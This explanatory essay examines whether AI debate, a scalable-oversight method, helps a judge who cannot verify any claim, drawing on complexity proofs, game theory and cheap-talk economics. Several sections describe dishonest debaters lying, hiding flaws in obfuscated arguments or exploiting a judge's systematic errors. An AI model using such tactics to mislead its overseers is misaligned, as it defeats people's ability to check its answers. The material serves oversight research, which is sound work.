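# Whether AI debate helps when judges cannot verify any claim directly

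## How AI debate works and what its judge must check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which developers reward whichever system wins, and over many debates the systems learn to make the kind of argument that wins. Researchers consider debate part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

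AI debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. A second system with the same abilities, rewarded for exposing the first, might catch falsehoods that the raters would miss.

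In the standard account of AI debate, the two sides narrow their dispute until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. It is much less clear how a debate can help when every claim concerns a fact the judge cannot observe.

### The 2018 game

Both debaters see the same question, and each states an answer (in the original version, the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following a plain instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater's only incentive is to raise its own chance of winning. After training, developers can skip the debate and just take the answer.

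Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration, and they stop when one of them sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. By then they are arguing about how long an expedited passport takes, which a judge can look up.

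The whole proposal rests on its authors' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent wins by refuting one part of it. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and the authors hope that honesty by both sides is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They do not present the claim as a theorem, and they write that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They also worry that a judge may go on believing a falsehood because he believed it before the debate began.

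### From a count of primes to a single number

Counting the prime numbers up to some very large number is the clearest example of how debate can shrink a dispute. The judge can test one number for primality but cannot test them all. So Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. Since the two halves add up to the total, a false total means that at least one half is false. Bob says which half he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until the disputed range holds one number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test that one number for primality to decide the debate.

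*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The honest debater, who argues for the true answer, says there are 8 primes up to 20. The dishonest debater says there are 9, with 5 up to 10 and 4 above. The 4 is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater disputes the 5. The dishonest debater then claims that 3 of those 5 are at or below 5 and 2 are between 6 and 10. The 3 is also correct, so the honest debater disputes the 2. The example in *Writeup* stops there, but the next step would be for the dishonest debater to name the 2 primes. Only 7 is prime in that range, so the dishonest debater would have to add a false one, such as 9, and the judge could settle the debate by noticing that 9 is 3 times 3.

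Wherever the dishonest debater had put the surplus prime, at 15 for instance, the honest debater could have followed it there. A debater who starts with the true count can give true counts for both halves at every split, so the opponent has no false count to attack. The procedure is also short, taking about thirty halvings for a range of about a billion numbers. A theorem in the same paper shows that debate before a fast and reliable judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes counting primes.

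"9 is prime" is a leaf claim, the last and smallest claim to which the debaters narrow their dispute, and the judge must decide it directly. The name comes from picturing all the possible lines of argument as a tree, of which a debate follows one branch to its end. If the judge could not tell whether 9 is prime and had only the debaters' word for it, thirty rounds of narrowing would leave the judge with the same disagreement about a smaller claim.

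### The coin that nobody shows

Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When a question comes with more material than a judge can take in, such as a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky, they let the debaters reveal small pieces of it. They write that this works only if the debaters cannot lie about what they reveal. They give the example of a coin flip, where debating heads or tails is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

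A game from the same paper shows how little debaters need to reveal. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob must disagree, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows to one spot, and she reveals that pixel. The judge never checks the other claims but can still give them some weight, because a debater can immediately expose a false claim about a pixel, and one who declines to do so has in effect conceded. The researchers played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they ran no formal trial.

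In the coin example, the debaters have no pixel to reveal. Either one can say "heads" as easily as "tails", and the opponent cannot make a false call harder to defend than a true one. One can turn this intuition into a proof. Bowman (2023) made much the same point about training in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. He said that rewarding debaters for winning does not lead them to make things up, because they have to back their factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or a piece of code that the judge can run.

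### Four things that "cannot verify" may mean

Researchers describe the judge in most debate experiments as someone who cannot verify the answer alone. This description fits four quite different situations, and debate's success in one is weak evidence that it works in the others.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge isn't allowed to see it. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could quote short passages, and the system marked each quotation as genuine, so the judge could trust the words, but not necessarily how a debater used them. With these verified quotations, as with the pixel in the photograph game, the judge does check something.

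In other cases the judge sees everything but lacks the skill to assess it. Barnes and colleagues used puzzles from a physics book. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. A judge with more training or patience could work out the answer, and a good debater may be able to lead an untrained judge through the steps. Such skill gaps matter here only for comparison, because the answer can be checked, even if not by this judge.

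Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated these two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, an experiment with large language models in every role. Some tasks hid an article from the judge, while others gave the judge and debaters the same information. Debate's advantage in hidden-text experiments weakens once the judge can see the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret this as a sign that some of the gain comes from fetching evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Debate can't provide that part of the gain when nobody can observe the fact in question, because there is no passage to fetch.

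An unobservable fact has a definite truth value, but the judge has no means of observing it. It may still leave a trace, which is an effect that can be observed now. For example, nobody saw a dinosaur walk across a particular valley, but somebody may find a fossil there. Most traces are circumstantial evidence, which makes an answer more or less likely without settling it. A judge can inspect the fossil but not the inference from the fossil to the animal, which two debaters can dispute indefinitely.

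Finally, there may be no trace at all. In a thought experiment in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, the fossil is lost or destroyed, and then everyone forgets that it existed. The dinosaur either was there or was not, but there is now no evidence either way. A common example among philosophers, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), is whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock.

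Realists hold that such a sentence is either true or false. Anti-realists who follow Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, deny this, arguing that nothing in how we use the sentence could connect it to a state of affairs we cannot detect. If there is no fact about the sneeze, then neither debater is the honest side and the judge has no correct verdict to reach. The definition of an unobservable fact given above has to assume realism, because otherwise we could not ask whether debate leads the judge to the truth.

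The debaters have seen the coin, just as they have read the hidden story. But the judge gets no verified glimpse of the coin, and so is no better placed than someone wondering about Socrates' sneeze. The debaters can convey what they know only if they can present some of it in a form that the judge need not take on trust.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge who gets 70 percent of debates right may have learned a lot from them or nothing, depending on how often the judge would have been right without debate. The simplest comparison is therefore the no-debate baseline, in which the judge answers the question alone. Kenton and colleagues call it direct question-answering. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, build this baseline into the experiment by having each judge choose an answer and state a confidence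 before reading the debate and again afterwards.

The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced it under that name and meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback. The judge questions one expert, and the experimenters assign that expert the correct answer half of the time. The expert gets twice the space a debater gets, so that each round allows as much argument as in debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which a person hears one model argue for one answer and decides whether to accept it.

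Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time lowers the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues instead use open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it actually produced. For unobservable facts, comparing debate with no debate is more informative than comparing it with consultancy, because it tests whether the debate adds anything to what the judge already believed.

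A judge's prior is the probability the judge assigns to an answer before hearing the debate. In the science-fiction experiments, the prior was close to even in 91 percent of debates (between 45 and 55 percent), because nobody can guess the plot of an invented story. Judges of real questions seldom start out so neutral.

Evidence moves a prior by way of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

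posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The guide *Bayes rule odds form* illustrates the rule with a murder. Before looking at the scene, an investigator thinks Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 to 2. The weapon is a lead pipe. The chance of a killer using one is about 60 percent if the killer is Plum and about 6 percent if it is Scarlet, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 10 to 2, or 5 to 1, which raises the probability that Plum did it from one third to five sixths. The investigator now thinks Plum is the more likely killer, even though nobody saw the murder and the pipe does not prove who committed it.

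The same ratio can also leave the likely answer unchanged. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a certain eye feature is ten times as common in people with Marfan syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, as in people without it. Since only one person in 15,000 has the syndrome, someone with the feature still has only about one chance in 1,500 of having it. Similarly, one good piece of circumstantial evidence will not change the mind of a judge who starts out nearly certain of the wrong answer.

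If a debater would have made a statement just as readily had the other answer been true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the judge's odds unchanged. For example, a debater assigned to argue for heads would say "the coin came up heads" just as readily if it had come up tails.

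## What the correctness proofs assume about the judge

Even if the judge learns nothing from bare statements, it still has to decide a leaf claim at the end of the debate, and every correctness proof for debate depends on that decision. In the proofs, an oracle answers the leaf claims. The oracle usually represents human judgment, and theorists treat it as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer.

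Theorists want two properties from a set of debate rules. Completeness means that a debater with a true claim can win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a false claim loses, or loses often enough for repeated debates to expose the lie, as long as the opponent plays well. Since 2018 theorists have tried several assumptions about what the debaters can compute, but have changed their assumptions about the judge much less.

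### A judge made of code

In the 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The debaters have no limit on their computation.

With no debate at all, H can settle only questions that a computer can answer quickly. If one debater may offer a solution for H to check, the range widens to questions whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. With two debaters, Alice wins if she has a move that survives every possible reply by Bob. Longer debates repeat the pattern, and Alice can force a win on question q exactly when

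∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

which reads "there is a first move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a further move for Alice", and so on until H accepts. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory however long it takes.

The proof is only a few lines long, because a textbook result already gives every PSPACE problem a formula of this kind. The judge H is built from that formula, so it fits the problem and is never wrong about the last statement. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies, since they intend debate for "fuzzy" human judges. The analogy is close for the count of primes, because H finishes by testing one number for primality, but H would have nothing to calculate if the question were about a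 coin that nobody shows it.

### "Correct" means what the oracle's answers imply

Later papers include human judgment in the definition of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes the drafting of laws and contracts as its motivating case and defines correctness there by human judgment. Its oracle can also include search results or a sensor reading. A camera pointed at a coin could therefore serve as an oracle for how the coin landed, but no such sensor exists for an unobservable fact.

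Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, state the assumption most plainly. For each leaf u they require

L(x_u) = O(q_u)

where L(x_u) is the correct answer to the leaf claim and O(q_u) is the oracle's answer to the matching question. The oracle cannot be wrong about a leaf, because its answer settles what "correct" means there.

Suppose a judge believes that coins usually land heads, and so always accepts the leaf claim "the coin came up heads". This coin landed tails. Under the definition, the correct answer is still heads, so the debater who says "heads" counts as honest and the completeness theorem guarantees that debater a win. The theorem is valid, but it only guarantees the answer that follows from the judge's leaf answers, which matches how the coin landed only if those leaf answers are accurate.

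This matters less for questions such as whether a contract clause is fair, where careful human judgment may be the best standard people have. But how a coin landed does not depend on what anyone would say about it after long reflection.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate a judge needs to inspect. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, across the debaters' messages and the original input, to reach the correct verdict.

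The judge needs to read surprisingly few bits of the debate. Suppose the question can be answered by running a large circuit, a network of simple logic operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for it, and the two values that feed into it. For a circuit of about a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the values take 3 more, so the judge reads 23 bits of a debate about a million bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this method to show that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

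They also prove a lower bound, and the proof is more relevant to unobservable facts than the headline number is. It uses two inputs that differ in a single bit but have opposite correct answers. One debater argues exactly as an honest debater would on the first input, and the other argues exactly as an honest debater would on the second. The same transcript is therefore possible on either input. A judge who never reads the differing bit sees no difference between the two cases, so they give the same verdict in both and are wrong in one.

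A judge may need to read only 20 bits out of a million, but must be able to read any of the million, because which bits matter depends on the dispute. If the dispute depends on a bit the judge cannot read, reading more of the transcript will not make up for it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Assuming unlimited computing power hides a practical problem that researchers noticed when they ran debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

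A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite, though no known practical method can find its factors. The honest debater shows that a reliable test declares the number composite. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying which one would be a step towards factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater must guess again. The debate ends at a tiny range where the dishonest debater is almost certainly right that there is no factor.

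Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that amount to factoring. They were more worried by the physics puzzles in their own experiments, where they could apparently build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle that looked like an honest one. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and then does the same one level down. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

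By the time such a debate reaches its leaves, the two sides disagree only about whether a claim is certainly true or very probably true. The researchers had worked out two honest arguments less than halfway, and each already contained around 30 claims. The widest gap at a leaf was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf. The researchers thought this was probably unreasonable to expect, and it would be harder still for a judge who cannot observe what the leaf is about.

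They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when searching it at random would turn up a flaw if there were one. That is possible when the argument is short, or when it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Asking many people about one disputed step

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2024 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then names one step he disputes, and the judge checks that step. "Doubly efficient" means both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power. But the argument has to be short enough to write out in full, in steps that people could check one by one.

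The debaters and the judge consult the oracle differently. A debater predicts what a person would say, and the proofs assume that these predictions are very accurate. The judge asks actual people. People disagree, so the oracle is stochastic, meaning that each query draws a person at random and returns that person's answer.

At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. The debaters then jointly draw a random number that neither can control and use it to pick yes with that probability. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough.

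One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3 in 4 chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. Bob objects. If about three quarters of the human raters see the flaw, Alice wins, but the raters have confirmed only her forecast of their opinions. If the flaw is real but most people overlook it, an accurate forecast is a low number, and the review probably still includes the flawed study.

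The same procedure can be applied to the unseen coin instead of the study. Half the raters say heads and half say tails, so Alice is safe if she reports 50 percent. The procedure then continues with a random draw that is unrelated to how the coin landed. Repeated sampling measures the raters' uncertainty precisely but does not reduce it.

The sampling also assumes that the answers are independent of each other. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* and specify that even repeated answers to the same query are independent. Averaging many independent answers removes chance differences between raters, but not a systematic error they all share.

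Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for small errors. They require the checking procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every oracle probability shifts by at most some small amount, the chance that the procedure accepts shifts by less than K times that amount. A population average easily meets this requirement because a few wrong answers barely change it, but checking whether an odd number of people said yes falls far short because one wrong answer reverses the result. When K is a fixed constant, the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. The constants printed in the protocol give about 20 million answers for K = 1, although they were chosen to make the proof work, not to keep the number of answers low.

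A judge who answers 50 percent on a decisive leaf whose true answer is yes is making a large error. The paper leaves open what debate can do when the oracle is wrong on some of its queries. It also suggests separating two kinds of uncertainty that its model treats alike: randomness in the world and the judge's ignorance of the truth.

### Estimates in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that narrow to one sub-claim at a time, and gives the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that sub-claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until they reach a leaf.

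Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick the false one and would usually fail. Under the newer rules, he gives each sub-claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice probably picks a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

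The human judge (the oracle) enters only in the last round. Before that, Alice earns points when she correctly predicts an inconsistency between Bob's estimate for a claim and his estimates for its parts. In the last round, the judge answers the leaf claim and the rules score Bob's estimate against that answer. Errors count most in this round. If the stability parameter described below is 4 and the debate has three levels, an error at the top counts 1/64 as much as an error of the same size at the leaf. Each estimate is therefore ultimately an estimate of what the judge would say. If neither debater can predict how the judge will answer a leaf claim, Bob does best to say 50 percent and Alice gains nothing by disputing it.

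Bob can also misuse his new role by giving slightly low probabilities to many true sub-claims, which can defeat a correct argument that needs all of them. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable decomposition, a way of breaking down her claim so that small errors in a few sub-claims don't change the conclusion. For a given number ρ (rho), the definition requires that if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

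For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, one sixth of all the studies would have to switch sides. If these are drawn at random from the favourable two thirds, each favourable study switches with probability (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, and the majority always disappears. An error rate of 1/4 per study can therefore produce a wrong conclusion with probability 1, so ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect low values like this in science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence.

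Only completeness needs stability. A dishonest Alice loses on average even if her decomposition is unstable, because Bob can still give estimates that she cannot improve on. But an honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable also loses. The paper accepts this as erring on the side of safety, since the judge cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. For example, a debater who knows the truth about a past event would lose if she could support it only through a long chain of delicate inferences.

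Under the theorem, Bob's computing effort also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, so ten sub-claims bring a factor of about a billion. The paper assumes that q is a small constant. The main theorem needed a repair because an earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability that each sub-claim, taken by itself, is wrong.

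### Picking sub-claims at random

A later protocol, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, does not use Bob's estimates. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. The answers are combined by a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. If it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues there. At the last sub-claim, Alice wins if her answer matches the oracle's.

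The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions a checker must ask. It is equivalent to the stability parameter ρ. The calculation that yields ρ also gives the probability with which Bob should pick each sub-claim. If the claim above them is a lie, these probabilities give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that is also a lie.

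In the running example, the claim is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do when there is no such majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable must be false entries. Bob picks one of these papers at random and finds a false entry at least one time in four. If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false entry could reverse the result. Bob would then have to check all 50, and the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive. An argument that fails if any one of its n sub-claims fails has a ρ of n.

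Over a debate of depth d, with d successive breakdowns, Bob's chance of ending at a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^d. This can save a lot of checking. A tree with 99 papers at each of three levels has 970,299 leaves, but with ρ = 4 a single random path exposes a lie at least 1 time in 64. Truthful play is also a dominant strategy here, meaning each side does best by following the rules whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

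Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument. He does not need to know which sub-claims are false, or anything else about the subject. This solves the obfuscation problem, but it also means that Bob supplies no facts. Only the oracle's answers at the leaves distinguish true claims from false ones. In the completeness proof, an honest Alice wins the last step because the oracle's answer there matches her claim.

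Li and colleagues also prove that no rules of this general kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker and compare two oracles that disagree about some of the leaves, so that Alice's main claim is true under one and false under the other. Alice argues the same way in both cases. If the checker asks the oracle m questions, its chances of accepting her claim in the two cases differ by at most m/ρ^d, so a checker that asks none accepts equally often in both. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 throughout the tree, the checker must ask at least 58 questions to be right 95 percent of the time in each case.

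This bound applies when human judgment is a black box that we can query but not look inside. In some areas of computer science, looking inside the box allows much stronger methods. The authors think this is implausible here, because someone would have to read the "code" that produces human judgments.

### 192 debates before a judge who makes mistakes

None of these papers analyzes this random-picking protocol when the judge sometimes misjudges a leaf. As an illustration, the arithmetic below applies the bound from Li and colleagues to such a judge.

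Take ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, so that each run exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64. In 192 runs, which is three times 64, the chance that a liar escapes every time is at most

(63/64)¹⁹² ≈ 0.05

so a judge who is always right about leaves catches the lie about 95 percent of the time. An honest debater never loses.

Now let the judge wrongly reject 1 percent of true leaves, and keep the rule that one rejection loses the debate. An honest debater survives all 192 runs with probability

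0.99¹⁹² ≈ 0.15

The repetition that catches liars also gives the judge 192 chances to make a mistake. A judge who judges true leaves correctly 99 percent of the time therefore rules against an honest debater about 85 percent of the time.

If the errors are random, counting rejections over many runs fixes this. Suppose the judge also wrongly accepts 1 percent of false leaves. The judge then rejects an honest debater's leaf in 1 percent of runs. For a liar the rate is at least 2.5 percent, because at least 1 leaf in 64 is false and the judge rejects nearly all of those, along with 1 percent of the true ones. Over 192 runs, an honest debater would get about 2 rejections and a liar about 5 or more, which can be too close to tell them apart reliably. Over 1,600 runs, the counts would be about 16 and at least 40. A judge who calls a debater dishonest at 27 or more rejections would then be wrong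 about 1 percent of the time or less, whether the debater is honest or lying.

More generally, write f for the share of true leaves that the judge rejects and h for the share of false leaves that the judge rejects. An honest debater's rejection rate is f. As long as h is at least as large as f, a liar's rate is at least

f + (h − f)/64

and everything depends on the gap, (h − f)/64. The number of runs needed grows roughly with one over the square of that gap, as the table shows for a liar who keeps the share of false leaves as low as the bound allows.

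| Judge's accuracy on leaves | Honest debater's rejection rate | Liar's rejection rate | Runs needed to be about 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | 10% | 11.25% | about 13,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 40.3% | about 530,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the judge decides each leaf by tossing a coin. True and false leaves then produce rejections equally often, so f equals h, the gap is zero, and a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. A judge with even a slight ability to tell true leaves from false ones could in principle compensate for its weakness with more runs, provided its errors are random. If the errors are systematic, a liar can build arguments from claims this judge tends to get wrong, and h may then fall below f.

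## Why unverifiable statements alone cannot separate truth from falsehood

If a judge can check nothing the debaters say and the debaters face no penalty for lying, no way of using their arguments beats guessing at random at the leaves when both argue as well as possible. This is true even though both debaters know the truth. For the coin that nobody reveals, a short proof follows from the theory of zero-sum games.

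### The same game whether the coin shows heads or tails

Someone tosses a coin and shows it to both debaters but not to the judge. One debater must argue for heads and the other for tails. They take turns making statements from a fixed set, up to a fixed number of turns, and the judge then uses a rule to reach a verdict from the transcript. The rule can be arbitrarily complex, and may reward detail, penalize hesitation or include some randomness.

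Assume that four things are the same whether the coin fell heads or tails:

- the judge's rule
- the statements each debater can make
- the debaters' rewards
- the debaters' abilities

Let x be the heads debater's plan for the debate, y the tails debater's plan, and w(x, y) the chance that the judge says "heads" when they follow these plans. The plans may include random choices. The heads debater wants w to be high and the tails debater wants it to be low. Because the statements and turns are limited in number, von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, gives

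max over x of min over y of w(x, y) = min over y of max over x of w(x, y) = v

The game therefore has a value, v. Whatever the other does, the heads debater has a plan that makes the probability of a "heads" verdict at least v, and the tails debater has a plan that keeps it at most v. Because w does not depend on how the coin landed, v is the same whether it landed heads or tails.

If the judge's prior for heads is p and both debaters play optimally, the verdict is correct with probability

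pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)

The first term is the chance that the coin fell heads and the judge says heads, and the second is the chance that it fell tails and the judge says tails. Their sum is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A judge can reach that maximum by skipping the debate and naming the more likely side.

Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 70 percent of the time. A judge who always says "heads" is right 70 percent of the time. If the debaters are evenly matched and each wins half of the debates, the judge is right only 50 percent of the time. A rule with v = 0.7, which matches the prior, is right 58 percent of the time.

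Longer debates and cleverer debaters may change v, the probability of a "heads" verdict, but they change it equally whether the coin landed heads or tails. Holding many debates about the same toss doesn't help either, because about 1,000v of every 1,000 debates would end in a "heads" verdict however the coin had landed.

The transcripts could still differ depending on how the coin fell, but a judge cannot use the difference to find the truth if the debaters play well. For example, the heads debater might open with a cheerful remark only when the coin really fell heads, because the remark does not affect the verdict. The judge learns nothing from the remark while ignoring it, and starting to reward it would create a new rule under which the heads debater does best to be cheerful every time. The proof applies to any rule, including the one a perfectly rational judge would settle on after thinking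 through the debaters' incentives. It does not apply to debaters who play badly, so a clumsy liar may still reveal the truth.

### Four ways out

Each of the four assumptions can fail, and each failure gives the judge a way to learn something.

**The verdict depends on a check.** Suppose the judge has a one in five chance of seeing the coin after the debate. If the coin is fair, the judge is right 60 percent of the time, because the judge is always right after seeing the coin and right half the time otherwise. But the judge would do equally well with the same chance of seeing the coin and no debate. Debate helps when the debaters direct the check to where it matters, as in the count of primes.

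**The evidence a debater can show depends on which answer is true.** Suppose a camera takes an unforgeable photograph whenever a coin lands heads. The debater arguing for heads will always show the photograph if there is one, so the judge can say "tails" whenever no photograph appears and always be right, even though nothing could prove tails directly. If only 40 percent of the photographs survive, the same rule is right 70 percent of the time with a fair coin, because the judge is right about every tails and 40 percent of the heads. Other traces of past events can serve the same purpose, though most are less decisive than a photograph.

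Suppose a debater gains 1 by winning, loses k by making a false claim, and may concede. If neither debater concedes, the judge tosses a fair coin. The debater on the wrong side can then expect 1/2 − k from lying and 0 from conceding. If k is more than 1/2, that debater concedes and the judge is always right. If k is less than 1/2, neither concedes and the judge is right half the time.

A smaller penalty for lying can still help if the judge's rule favors one side. Suppose the penalty k is 0.2 and the judge says "heads" only 19 percent of the time when both debaters insist they are right. The expected gain from falsely claiming heads is then slightly less than the penalty, so nobody does it, and the judge is always right when the coin fell tails. When it fell heads, the tails debater still gains by lying, and the judge is right 19 percent of the time. With a fair coin, the judge is right just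 under 60 percent of the time overall.

Penalizing a debater for lying requires someone who can tell that it lied. If the fact is unobservable, an auditor can't tell any better than the judge can. The debater must then have some other reason not to lie, such as a reluctance that developers have trained into it.

**False accounts are harder to construct.** Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, means that how well a debater can argue depends on whether its side is true. If debaters can say only "heads" or "tails" about a coin toss, the lie is as easy to say as the truth. A liar who must give a long account of the toss has more to invent and keep consistent, and cross-examination tries to exploit this. The judge does not need to see the coin but must be able to recognise a contradiction.

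### Cheap talk

Economists have studied a very similar problem since the early 1980s. They use "cheap talk" for messages that the receiver cannot verify and that do not directly affect either side's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the possible numbers are divided into intervals, and the receiver learns only which interval contains the true one.

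In a common version of the model, a number t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action as close as possible to t, but the sender wants that action to be as close as possible to t + b, where b measures how far their interests diverge. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would gain by reporting t + b instead of t.

A cruder report can survive. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. The receiver answers "low" with c/2 and "high" with (1 + c)/2, the midpoints of the two intervals. A sender whose number is exactly c must be indifferent between these answers, so c + b must lie halfway between them, which gives

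c = 1/2 − 2b

The line falls at 0.3 when b = 0.1 and reaches zero when b = 0.25. For any larger b, the receiver learns nothing. Economists call this babbling. The receiver ignores the message, so the sender has no reason to make it informative.

Information passes in this model only because both sides want the action to rise with t. The debater arguing for heads shares no such interest with the judge, since a "heads" verdict earns that debater the same reward however the coin landed. A debate about an unrevealed coin is therefore cheap talk with the greatest possible conflict of interest. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof of the theorem behind the intervals, but the theorem itself is sound.

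### Documents that can be hidden but not forged

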